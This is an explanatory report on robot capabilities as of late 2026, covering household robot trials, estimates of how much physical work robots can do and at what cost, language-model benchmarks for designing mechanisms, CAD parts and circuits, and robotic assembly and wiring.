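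The homes and objects were new to the robot. Before the experiments, Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the training data for the three tasks. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that Figure had already trained the robot's model on each task in other places. The robot was Figure's own humanoid, so the test provides no evidence about controlling an unfamiliar robot.

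With 420 attempts, the true success rate is probably between about 52% and 61%, though the range should be slightly wider because attempts in the same home share the same furniture and lighting. A rate measured over 420 attempts is much firmer evidence than a video. Adcock also posted four hours of footage, which is less than the 14 hours that 420 attempts averaging two minutes each would last.

Figure also tested why the model succeeded. It trained a second policy with the same design and task data, but without pretraining it on Index, the company's large collection of videos of people going about their lives. Contributors record the videos with phones and wearable cameras, and Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the collection grows by about 50,000 hours a day. Without this pretraining, the policy succeeded in about 9% of attempts. People have different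 bodies from Figure's robot, so the comparison is good evidence that experience from one kind of body can help to control another. But the model still needed separate data for each task.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds a comparison with Helix 02, which had to be trained on data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and had the same success rate across the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single familiar site. This is progress, but it also implies that Helix 02 often failed even in a place it had been trained on. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore be in handling objects rather than in adapting to an unfamiliar home.

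A robot can look competent on video and still fail 44% of the time, partly because missing one step of a long task fails the whole task. If a robot succeeded at tidying a room with 14 toys 56% of the time, it would be putting away each toy with about 96% reliability. Its owner would often find one toy left on the floor, which is a failure under Figure's rules even though most of the work is done. Having to stop the robot before it hurt someone would also count as one failure, so the 56% doesn't distinguish a leftover toy from a danger that an owner would care about far more.

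If the three chores had equal success rates and failed independently, the robot would finish all three about 18% of the time. It was also slow at some of them, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, a product for daily use would have to be close to perfect and work safely around children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

### How much physical work robots can do

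Epoch AI rated a few tasks in detail. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (30 September 2026) tries to cover the whole US economy. It defines robots as "autonomous physical machines that sense and act" and concludes that they can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks.

The study covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations, and Claude did part of the rating. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) describes the scale, which runs from E0 to E3 and rises as robots need less help from their surroundings. At E0, robots can't do the task at all. At E1, they can do it only in a place built for them, such as an assembly line. At E2, they can do it in places with some order, such as warehouses, and at E3, they can do it in unpredictable places, such as public roads.

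By this measure, 26.3% of physical work is at E0, 49.8% is at E1, and about 24% is at E2 or E3. Robots therefore need a purpose-built setting for two-thirds of the physical work they can do. Physical tasks take up 46% of US working time, so robots could do 34% of all work if employers rebuilt workplaces for them, but only about 11% in places not built for them.

This explains most of the apparent conflict with Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could clean an ordinary kitchen from start to finish, and none could. Anthropic broke jobs into separate tasks and gave some credit if a robot could do a task anywhere. Both findings can be correct, but the 11% is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a robot could start work now.

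BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved 5G coverage at its South Carolina plant for a pilot of an earlier Figure robot. Over ten months, the robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding, moving more than 90,000 in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. It worked an average of about four hours a day, far short of the 20 hours that could make up for slow movements, though long hours may not have been a goal of the pilot.

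Drivers had the highest exposure scores, with taxi drivers at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Nurses and general repair workers were among the least exposed, since robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled settings. According to Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, a robot can move goods in a warehouse that has been adapted for it, but has more trouble stocking a shop shelf.

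*How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion with a different method, linking 16 robot capabilities to the abilities that 774 occupations require. Exposure was highest in physically intensive jobs with lower wages and education requirements. Removing any one capability hardly changed the ranking, but removing all the capabilities for handling objects changed it a lot, so the ranking depends heavily on how good one thinks robot hands are. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging but not decisive, because both relied partly on language models for their ratings and could share the same misconception.

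### What the 0.3% is a share of

Anthropic also compared the yearly cost of a robot with the cost of employing a person, and found that robots were competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. This is a share of all work, weighted by the time people spend on it, as Dagens PS and 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, report. Headlines often put it after the figure of about three-quarters for physical tasks, which makes it look like a share of physical work.

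The share is about 0.65% of physical work alone and about 0.9%, or roughly one hour in 110, of the work that robots can do at all, but the conclusion is the same either way.

Hand packing is the main example of a job where robots already compete with people on cost. A robot costs about $45,400 a year against $49,000 for a worker, and robots can do 97% of the job. For welders, cleaners and dishwashers, automation costs from 3.8 to nearly six times as much as a person. The main problem in automating a welder's job is the tasks besides welding, which include moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the work. Automating all of that brings the cost to about five times the worker's. An employer could buy a robot for the welding alone and keep a person for the rest, so comparing whole jobs probably underestimates how much robots will be used.

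Another reason for the small share is that robots are best at low-wage work. Workers in highly exposed jobs earn an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 in unexposed ones.

There is also a selection effect. Where a robot became clearly cheaper than a person years ago, the employer probably bought the robot, so a survey of the work people still do will find few tasks where robots are cheaper. Anthropic's historical results fit this explanation, since wages and employment fell more over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots. The 0.3% is therefore better read as the amount of human work that robots are now ready to take over than as a measure of how much robots have affected the economy.

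### Forty years or nine

Anthropic projects that if robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, by about 3% a year, robots will take 40 years to become competitive for 10% of job tasks. The time needed to close a cost gap is:

years = ln(gap) ÷ −ln(1 − yearly fall)

If a robot costs five times as much as a worker and its cost falls 3% a year, it will match the worker's cost in about 53 years (ln 5 ÷ −ln 0.97). Over 40 years, the same rate cuts the robot's cost by 70%, enough to match the worker's if the robot starts out 3.4 times as expensive. The projection therefore implies that for about a tenth of all work, a robot costs no more than 3.4 times as much as a person.

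The result depends almost entirely on the 3% annual fall in price, and some robots have become cheaper much faster. Hindustan Times reports that a research humanoid cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s and an equivalent now costs about $50,000. Counting from 2005, that is a fall of about 13% a year. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, or about 47% a year.

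| Yearly fall in cost | Time to close a gap of 5 | Time to close a gap of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 53 years | 40 years |
| 13% | 12 years | 9 years |
| 47% | 2.5 years | 2 years |

The bottom row is not a realistic forecast. Unitree's average price may have fallen partly because it sold more small, cheap models, and no product can keep halving in price for long. The middle row is more plausible for humanoids, but most robots that can do paid work today are arms, vehicles and specialised machines from older industries. Their prices may well keep falling slowly.

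If robot costs fall by 3% a year, a fivefold gap between robot costs and wages closes in 53 years, or in 40 if wages also rise by 1% a year relative to other prices.

A lower purchase price may also help less than the formula suggests, because buyers pay for installation, maintenance, supervision and changes to the building too. If a system costs five times as much as a worker and the robot accounts for half of that, the system would still cost two and a half times as much as the worker even if the robot were free. 최 reports that a further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the share of working time in which robots are competitive only from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

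Better software can reduce costs that the price trend leaves out. Cleaning robots are expensive partly because they are slow and can do only some parts of the job. A robot that learns to work twice as fast at the same price costs half as much per room. Robots that fail less often also need fewer workers standing by. Coding agents can already write the software to connect a new arm, which makes installation cheaper. Anthropic's projection extends a price trend from decades when robots had none of this software. It is a reasonable estimate of the effect of cheaper hardware alone, but it is probably too slow for robots whose software is also improving.

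## Designing new hardware

A robot's designer has to choose the motors, arm lengths and wall thicknesses that are already fixed in a bought robot, as well as the program that controls the robot, and these choices affect one another. A stronger motor is heavier, so the arm that carries it must be stiffer, which adds more weight. The motor also draws more current, so it produces more heat and needs a bigger battery. The finished design must meet limits on strength, heat, power and cost, and a workshop has to be able to make it.

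By autumn 2026, frontier models could design simple mechanisms and small robots that worked in simulation, and many of the robots also worked when people built them. The models did much worse on complicated mechanisms and on robots that had to do several jobs.

### Choosing a body and a controller together

Call the body m and the controller c, and let J(m, c) measure how well they perform together, for example how far a robot walks in ten seconds. The designer wants the pair with the highest J among all bodies that meet the limits:

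best J = max over m of [ max over c of J(m, c) ]

The inner maximum means that each body needs its own controller before anyone can judge it. Suppose two robots walk these distances:

| Body | Controller tuned for short legs | Controller tuned for long legs |
|---|---|---|
| Short legs | 6 metres | 3 metres |
| Long legs | 2 metres | 9 metres |

A better robot body can perform worse than the old one if it is tested with the old controller. For example, an engineer who fits long legs without changing the controller might see the distance the robot travels fall from 6 metres to 2, and reject the better body. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a paper on robot design, describes a remedy from earlier research that lets controllers adapt to new bodies before those bodies have to compete with other designs.

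Training a controller for each body makes the search slow. If training a walking policy takes three minutes, judging 5,000 bodies takes 250 hours on one processor. Researchers save time by starting a new body with its parent's controller, or by training one controller for many bodies. But if the reused controller suits a new body badly, comparing that body with others is unfair.

### A gripper, from requirements to drawings

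Suppose a laboratory wants its robot arm to lift a glazed ceramic cylinder that none of its grippers fits. The cylinder weighs 0.5 kilograms and is 60 millimetres wide, and the glaze may crack if a gripper finger presses with more than 40 newtons. The cylinder starts to slide on a rubber-covered board when the board is tilted to about 22 degrees, so the coefficient of friction between the glaze and the rubber is tan 22°, or about 0.4.

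The arm accelerates upwards at up to 2 metres per second squared, so the grip has to support 0.5 × (9.8 + 2) = 5.9 newtons. If each of two rubber-covered fingers presses with a force F, then:

2 × 0.4 × F ≥ 5.9, so F ≥ 7.4 newtons

The designer chooses 15 newtons, about twice the minimum.

For the geometry, two jaws slide on a rail and open to 80 millimetres, which leaves 10 millimetres on each side of the cylinder. A gear with a radius of 10 millimetres sits between two toothed bars and moves both jaws equally. If friction wastes a quarter of the motor's effort, the gear needs this torque:

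torque = 2 × 15 newtons × 0.01 metres ÷ 0.75 = 0.4 newton-metres

One candidate motor stalls, or stops turning, at 1.6 newton-metres, where it draws 2 amps from a 6-volt supply, so its resistance is 3 ohms. Current is roughly proportional to torque, so holding the cylinder takes 0.5 amps and produces 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 watts of heat. A smaller motor that stalls at 0.5 newton-metres and 1 amp could also hold the cylinder, but it would draw 0.8 amps and produce 3.8 watts in a smaller case, so it might overheat.

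At full current, the larger motor would make each finger press with 60 newtons and crack the glaze. The circuit therefore needs a motor driver that limits the current to 1 amp, which limits the force to 30 newtons. It also needs a separate voltage regulator for the microcontroller, because the motor's starting current can pull the supply voltage down and reset the chip.

The current limit affects the fingers. A printed plastic finger 60 millimetres long, 15 wide and 6 thick has a bending stress of 10 megapascals at 15 newtons and 20 megapascals at 30 newtons. If the plastic breaks between its printed layers at about 20 megapascals, the finger could break at 30 newtons. Making it 8 millimetres thick lowers the stress at that force to about 11 megapascals.

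The program closes the jaws until the current reaches 0.5 amps and then holds it there. With a gear half the size, the same program would make the jaws press twice as hard, so even this simple controller is specific to one gripper's hardware.

In simulation, the designer has the gripper grasp, lift and release the cylinder several times under different conditions. If dust lowers the friction coefficient to 0.2, the fingers need 14.8 newtons, which leaves almost no margin. The designer then gives the workshop drawings with every dimension, material and tolerance, including the clearance between the rail and the holes in the jaws, because the jaws stick if it is too small and the fingers tilt if it is too large.

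### Automated design before language models

Researchers automated parts of this process long before language models. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) had a program evolve robots from bars, linear motors and artificial neurons. The program started with 200 empty designs. It repeatedly copied one of the better designs, changed the copy at random, simulated how far the copy crawled and replaced another design with it. A run took 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulations.

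A 3D printer made three of the winning bodies with working joints, and people only had to snap in the motors. The table shows how far each robot moved, with the physical distances adjusted for the smaller size of the printed robots.

| Robot | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The arrow and the pusher fell short mainly because their limbs slipped, which the simulator's friction model had not predicted. The robot that went furthest in simulation also fell short by the most. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but one is to be expected, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs will also keep some whose scores are inflated by simulator errors.

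Random changes are a slow way to search because most of them make a design worse. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, used gradient descent instead, the method that trains neural networks. A differentiable simulator calculates how much a small change in each design parameter would affect performance, and the program changes all the parameters at once in the direction that helps:

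new m = old m + step size × ∂J/∂m

According to Scientific American's *Computers Sculpt Hopping Gelatinous Robots*, the design parameters were the positions of the muscles and the positions and sizes of the holes in the robot's soft body. The University of Vermont reported that the program needed only a few rounds and could run on a cheap personal computer. The team cast a design in soft rubber, and the resulting robot walked.

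This speed depends on a simulator that can calculate the gradient and on a design that can change gradually. A hole can grow by a tenth of a millimetre, but a design can't go from a wheel to a leg, or from one catalogue motor to the next, in steps that small.

### From a text prompt to a walking robot

Generative models let a search start from a plausible body instead of from scratch. *Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, 2024) used Meshy, a program that turns text into 3D shapes, to produce four-legged bodies from descriptions such as "frog" or "bread". People discarded shapes that were lopsided or did not have four legs. Software then cut each remaining body into limbs, placed eight joints and made room for the motors, battery and controller.

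The researchers then ran two nested loops, much like the two maximums in the formula. The inner loop used reinforcement learning to train a walking policy for each body in a few minutes. The outer loop kept the best 100 robots and made 100 new ones by altering them or mixing their parts. The winning bodies were generally longer and wider when the researchers favoured accurate speed, and they were lighter when the researchers favoured low energy use.

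Ringel and colleagues printed and assembled four of the robots, taking about a day for each. The robots walked by replaying joint positions from a simulation with a target speed of 0.1 metres per second. The researchers considered the transfer successful but gave no measured speeds, so readers can't compare simulation with reality as they can in the table from 2000.

Later systems gave language models more of the design work. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had a language model propose a robot body together with the reward for training its controller, and the results beat human-engineered designs on eight tasks. Proposing both together makes sense because a poor reward trains a poor controller, which makes a good body look bad. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), the language model instead writes the design's limits and goals as equations in an engineering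 model, and a separate optimiser picks the design. An engineer can check the equations before trusting the result.

Some of these designs became physical machines. *RobotDesignGPT* (2026) cites a tomato-picking gripper that a person designed with a language model, and a working quadcopter built with a language model's help. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) notes that most work on designing bodies and controllers together has focused on robots that move around rather than ones that handle objects. One exception it cites is a project that optimized a soft gripper's stiffness and grasping positions together. In physical tests, that gripper significantly outperformed hand-designed ones.

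### Drawing a part that meets its requirements

Engineers usually draw parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software. In parametric CAD, the file stores the steps and dimensions that produce a shape, so changing one number updates the whole part. A frontier model can write such a file as code.

A part that looks correct may still fail. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) had eight models each write programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those also met the stated dimensions and basic manufacturing rules. In one case, a single parameter wrongly changed two features. The part passed at its default size, but at the smallest setting the simulated stress was three times that of the reference part.

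These models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and each got only one try. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested 13 newer combinations of model and agent software, which could run the CAD program and correct their work. The score for each part combines its geometric similarity to a reference, g, with its agreement with the specified dimensions, s:

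score = 2gs ÷ (g + s)

A part with every dimension correct (s = 1) but a similarity of 0.265 scores 0.42. The score is zero if either value is zero.

| Task | Best average score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a description | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Build a part, then an edited version | 44.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 84.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
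| All 100 tasks | 61.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The score on drawings stands out most because the previous version, Claude Opus 5, got 62.6% with the same agent software. On written descriptions, the new version gained only about one point. The tasks used different parts, so the gap doesn't prove that drawings are easier for models than text.

Across all 13 systems, 30% of attempts scored zero, usually because the geometry failed. Long specifications also caused failures. One plate with triangular openings had 86 dimensions, and ten wrong or unmeasurable ones were enough for a zero. Nine systems scored zero on it, but Fable 5.1 got every dimension right.

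The scoring can also be too harsh. A part with an identical shape may lose points if the model made it by different steps, and the checker may miss a correct dimension if the model stored it in an unexpected form. A score of 61% therefore doesn't mean that 39% of the parts were useless. A perfect score also doesn't mean that a part will bear its load, since Chen and colleagues did not test strength. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $3 and 14 minutes per task.

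### Mechanisms that have to work

Mechanisms are harder to design than single parts because their parts have to move together. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, from scissors to alarm clocks. Each request described what the machine should do and let the model choose the mechanism. To pass, a design had to perform every function in a physics simulation without its parts intersecting.

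Each model had one three-hour attempt at each of the 46 mechanisms. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded with 32, GPT-6 Astra with 22, Grok 4.6 with 19 and Kimi K3 with 14. Fable 5.1 solved 27 of the 31 simpler mechanisms but only five of the 15 most complex ones, and no other model solved more than one of those 15. GPT-6 Astra also set up the final tests for every model's designs, but a program decided the results from the recorded motion, and Fable 5.1 still scored well above GPT-6 Astra.

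The help that models received made a large difference:

| Help | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Tests of every function, pass or fail only | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Tests of every function, with measurements | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

GPT-6 Astra scored zero partly because it ended runs early. But a simulator alone was not enough, because the models often tested parts of a machine separately. GPT-6 Astra tested a clock's timekeeping for ten simulated minutes, and also its striker, but never tried setting, sounding and stopping the alarm in sequence. The clock's hour wheel overlapped its alarm lever. In another design, a bicycle's steering hit the frame.

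Measurements helped Fable 5.1 fix its gripper design. The gripper had to hold a block against a 5-newton pull, release it and grasp it again. The first grasp worked, so a test that stopped there would have passed the faulty design. But the block tipped over on release, and the second grasp closed on nothing, measuring 0 newtons instead of the required 10. Fable 5.1 widened the finger pads from 12 to 20 millimetres, enlarged the block's support and reduced the maximum input force from 50 to 35 newtons. The second grasp then reached 14.4 newtons.

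Removing the designing model's access to images made surprisingly little difference. GPT-6 Astra still solved 20 mechanisms and Grok 4.6 solved 18. Models that misread camera images while steering a robot may therefore be better at design, where they can calculate distances from the CAD file.

### Designing circuit boards

A circuit board designer first draws a schematic, which specifies the components and their connections, and then arranges the components and copper tracks on the board. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested how well models design schematics. Models were given the requirements for 300 real projects and the components' datasheets. They had to divide the circuit into modules, choose components, wire each module and join the modules together. Software checked the connections against electrical rules, then simulated the voltages and currents.

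The best model passed 8.15%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of physical intuition. They also point out that mistakes are more damaging in hardware than in software. A bug in a program usually produces an error message, while one wrong power connection can destroy the board.

Reading circuits is much easier for models than designing them. In *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan and Turnbull, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview correctly answered 93% of questions about existing boards when given the design as structured text. A question about a finished board typically has one answer somewhere in the files, whereas a designer has to get every connection right.

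The 8.15% result comes from early-2026 models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current models can probably do much better. It also does not measure how well models lay out a circuit board, which requires removing heat and keeping electrical noise away from sensitive signals.

### Designing whole robots

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test so far, combining the body, the motors and the program. It gave coding agents about 3,000 toy-style building parts of 132 types, along with motors, gears and a battery box. Agents could sometimes add a 3D-printed part of their own design. The robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap, a rope or a seesaw, each with three difficulty levels.

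Each agent had 30 simulations per obstacle. A design passed if it followed the building rules and its robot stayed upright and reached the goal in time, even when the robot started a millimetre out of place or a twentieth of a second late. The table shows the share of obstacles each agent passed in simulation without a printed part. The last column instead shows how many of the ten easy obstacles a single robot could cross, with a printed part and 300 simulations.

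| Agent's model | Easy | Medium | Hard | One robot for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 80% | 30% | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 60% | 40% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90% | 40% | 20% | 3 |

Each percentage comes from ten obstacles with one run each, so a 20-point gap is a difference of only two obstacles. The agents' advantage over automated search is much clearer, because random search and an evolutionary program passed no obstacles with the same parts and number of simulations. The search programs built wheeled and tracked vehicles, while the agents also built legs, booms and trolleys that hung from the rope. The agents already knew about machines such as cable cars, so they didn't have to discover those designs by chance.

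Designing a single robot for all the obstacles was harder because the requirements conflict. The robot needs high clearance for the bumps, a narrow body for the narrow bridge, and a light body that can hang for the rope. When specialist agents each worked on one obstacle and another agent combined their designs, three of the models improved, clearing seven obstacles in the best arrangement.

The agents also tended to persist with a failing idea. Only 4% of their revisions changed the basic concept, and runs that never passed went through a median of 33 simulations without improving. But trying more ideas didn't predict success. Opus 5.5 tried the fewest ideas before passing, and its first idea worked in 57% of its runs, so much of its advantage seems to come from choosing a good concept at the start.

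The successful designs were needlessly complicated, with a median of 114 pieces, or 2.6 times as many as the simplest passing design for the same task. The agents had not been rewarded for making a robot easy to assemble. When asked for lighter robots, they typically removed 30% to 48% of the weight.

The controllers were much simpler than the bodies. Each program was a fixed list of motor speeds and times, with no sensors to correct it, as in the robots of 2000. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models can design mechanisms, but not that they can design a body along with a closed-loop controller.

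### Whether design will follow coding

Coding agents may become good at designing hardware because the work resembles writing software. A CAD model can be a program, a circuit can be a list of connections, and a simulation can serve as a software test. Nehme and colleagues argue that coding agents became capable by writing code, running it and reading the failures, and that the same method now works for machines. Consistent with this, a single reply from Opus 5.5 without a simulator passed two of their 30 obstacle tasks, while the same model with repeated simulation and a printed part passed 24. Simulation also makes designs easier to revise. *On the use of simulation in robotics* gives the example of a rover's suspension, which an engineer can change in a simulator by editing a few numbers.

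The main objection is that a simulator can be wrong in ways a software test usually is not. Nehme and colleagues first built their simulator from public data about the parts. People built 15 robots that had passed in it, and none crossed the real obstacle. One type of pin held less than a fifth of the assumed load. After an agent corrected the simulator using measurements and videos, 66% of the designs that passed also worked when built, though only 42% did at the hardest level.

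More detailed simulations are often too slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 89 minutes to simulate six seconds of a three-stage gearbox tooth by tooth, but each test was limited to five minutes. Agents could replace the teeth with an equation for the force that the gears transmit, which made such tests practical. However, this equation can't show gears slipping apart, which is one of the ways the first 15 robots failed.

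Missing design data is another limit. Public software often comes with its tests, bug reports and earlier versions, while a published CAD file may contain only the final shape, without the loads the part must bear, the versions that broke or the reasons for its dimensions. Srinivasan and Turnbull cite a lack of text-based circuit-board datasets. *BenchCAD* (2026) contains 17,900 CAD programs for 106 families of industrial parts, which is useful but tiny compared with the amount of public code.

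Models can produce some of the missing data themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest training them on records of designs, failed tests and repairs, which agents can generate by the thousand in simulation. These records would help a model learn to find colliding parts or wrong gear ratios, but they would help less with friction, because they would repeat the simulator's errors in modeling it.

The size of the problem therefore depends on how well a simulator predicts the property that matters. Clearances, gear ratios and the voltages in a simple circuit are fairly easy to calculate, so models could get better at designs that depend on them about as fast as they get better at coding. Grip, wear and loose joints are harder to calculate, and all four models in Zhang and colleagues' tests did worst on mechanisms that rely on contact between parts.

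## Building, testing and improving new hardware

Turning a finished design into a machine requires getting the parts, assembling and wiring them, calibrating and testing the result, and changing the design when a test fails. By late 2026, software could do much of the planning in this cycle and machines could make most of the parts, but people still did most of the assembly and wiring of one-off prototypes.

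### From drawings to a tested gripper

The table shows how the work typically divides for a small device such as the gripper for ceramic cylinders.

| Step | Software | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Compares parts and places orders | Warehouse robots pick many of the items | Unpack and check the delivery |
| Fabrication | Turns drawings into tool movements | Printers, mills and laser cutters make the parts | Load material and clean up the parts |
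| Assembly | Plans the order of the steps | Robot arms join parts on lines built for one product | Fit, screw and glue most prototypes |
| Wiring | Draws up the wiring plan | Machines place and solder components on boards | Route loose cables and plug most of them in |
| Calibration | Fits corrections to measurements | The new device moves through test positions | Attach gauges and known weights |
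| Testing | Runs trials and records data | Test rigs repeat a movement | Reset the scene and replace broken parts |
| Revision | Finds likely causes and edits the design | Scanners measure worn parts | Take the device apart |

The steps affect one another. If the gripper's motor is out of stock, the substitute may have screw holes in different places, so the agent would have to redraw the motor mount before anyone prints it.

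Calibration can also reveal a design error. The design assumes that friction wastes a quarter of the motor's effort, so a current of 0.5 amps should make each finger press with 15 newtons. If a technician puts a force gauge between the fingers and it reads 13 newtons, friction is wasting 35%, and the program needs about 0.58 amps to reach 15 newtons. An agent can calculate this in seconds, but it can't tell from one reading whether the rail is dirty, the gear is rubbing or the original assumption was wrong, so somebody has to inspect the hardware.

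### Directing people or directing robots

An AI model can get a machine built without controlling a robot. Contract manufacturers accept drawings and circuit files online and ship finished parts. A technician can then assemble the parts by following the model's instructions. In the design studies that produced physical robots, from the evolved crawlers of 2000 to the toy-brick robots of 2026, people did at least some of the assembly.

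A machine that a technician builds from a model's instructions is evidence that the model can design, buy parts and write clear instructions. It is weaker evidence that the model could manage without people, because a good technician who notices a bracket drawn upside down will turn it over, whereas a robot would install it as drawn unless the model had checked for that mistake.

Delivery times and wages limit what an AI can build when people do the work. If its own robots do the work instead, it can build only what robots can assemble, which so far is not much outside production lines.

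### Cables and connectors

In Rivière and Denain's test of robot wiring, a robot must connect at least three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer's case, and the computer must then start and work normally. In February 2026 they placed this task under "significant limits in lab" because no robot had attempted all of it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables at a computer's front panel. Another system had inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs, which is notable because the connectors were on flexible cables that twist and sag. But all of these sockets were easy to reach, whereas a computer case is cramped and hides much of what the robot needs to see.

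Robots have since inserted more kinds of connector, though they still fail too often for a factory. In *Contact Harness* (November 2026), an agent based on a vision-language model could ask for different kinds of sensor data as it worked. It failed 14 of 150 insertions. Some small plugs rotated between the robot's fingertips when pressed against the socket, and a tighter grip would have damaged the touch sensor. A Micro USB plug took up so few pixels that the agent couldn't tell whether it had jammed.

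At that rate, a robot wiring up a machine with 30 connectors without retries would get them all right only about 5% of the time. CATL's claimed 99% success rate would raise this to 74%.

*OV-PEAR* (2026) used a compliant controller, which lets the arm give way slightly so that a plug can slide into place. The controller could correct errors of up to about 5 millimetres and 3 degrees. The robot usually found and grasped the plug, but the insertion could still fail if the plug then shifted in the gripper.

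Training on one connector at a time gives similar results. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) reports an average success rate of 92.8% on five types of connector, after about an hour of human demonstrations. A new type needs new demonstrations, and the paper notes that industrial automation requires success rates close to 100%.

Flexible cables are especially hard to align. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) describes a machine that completed 67 of 80 ribbon-cable assemblies. In separate tests of each stage, it aligned the cable in 43 of 50 trials and fully inserted an already aligned cable in 49 of 50.

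Two other experiments come closer to working inside a computer. The system in *MCFR* (2026) plugged in tiny board-to-board connectors in the tight space inside a real smartphone. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot pressed a memory module into its slot, but it started with the module already in its gripper and didn't have to close the retaining clips. No robot appears to have done the whole computer task yet. The robotics software company Intrinsic writes in *Enabling the next generation developer ecosystem for intelligent robotics* that server trays and solar panels still take a great deal of manual cable work. It ran a contest on this problem in 2026, with $180,000 in prizes.

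### Flat-pack furniture

Axios' *Robot builds IKEA chair, almost autonomously* (2018) reports that a robotic system at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The system put together the chair's frame using mostly off-the-shelf arms and basic sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly*.

Rivière and Denain nevertheless rated furniture assembly as "early research" in 2026, because their test is much harder. The robot has to build a piece of furniture it was not trained on, such as a dressing table, in at most four times the time an average person takes, and the result has to be sound enough for normal use. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot at Berkeley held shelf planks in position, and a person drove all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the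 last plank had special handles for it to grasp.

*FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) trained a policy to assemble three full-size IKEA products using two robot arms. In simulation, the policy completed a side table in 98% of attempts, a shelf in 85% and the IVAR chair in 56%. The policy it was built on, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed none before the extra training.

The researchers tested only the chair on physical robots. After training on 100 human demonstrations, the robot assembled it in 6 of 15 attempts (40%). The researchers also tested each of the seven stages separately, starting from a correct partial assembly, and the robot succeeded 67% to 87% of the time. If the stages were independent, these rates would imply a success rate of only about 17% for the whole chair, so the 40% may include some luck. With 15 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from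 about 16% to 68%.

The robot also didn't use screws. Ma and colleagues put magnets in the screw holes, so parts snapped together even when they were a centimetre out of place, and came apart at 1.5 centimetres. With screws, the robot would have to position each one far more accurately and then turn a tool without slipping. The parts also started within 3 centimetres of their expected positions instead of in a box.

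*A3D* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows some progress on unfamiliar parts. Its system learns where one arm should support a piece of furniture while the other works on it, and adjusts the support if the piece moves. It worked on varied shapes and types of furniture, both in simulation and on real robots. Epoch AI's test requires other skills besides holding a part steady, so the rating still seems about right.

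### Who assembles robots in a robot factory

Factories avoid many of these problems by building the same product thousands of times. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou that it described as "robots building robots". UBTECH's own humanoids load, stack and carry materials there, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*. Final assembly relies on other equipment, including robot arms, lifting aids and worktables that turn the product to the right angle. People also do some of the precision assembly, according to the Turkish news report *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* in Sözcü.

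According to MERICS's *UBTech*, UBTECH said in January that its Walker S2 humanoids were at most half as efficient as human workers, so it makes sense to have them carry boxes and leave work on the joints to specialised machines.

Each humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, so even if a machine drove 99.99% of them correctly, nearly one robot in five would have at least one badly driven screw. A production line therefore has to find and correct mistakes as it goes. Another Chinese humanoid line, in Foshan, has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*.

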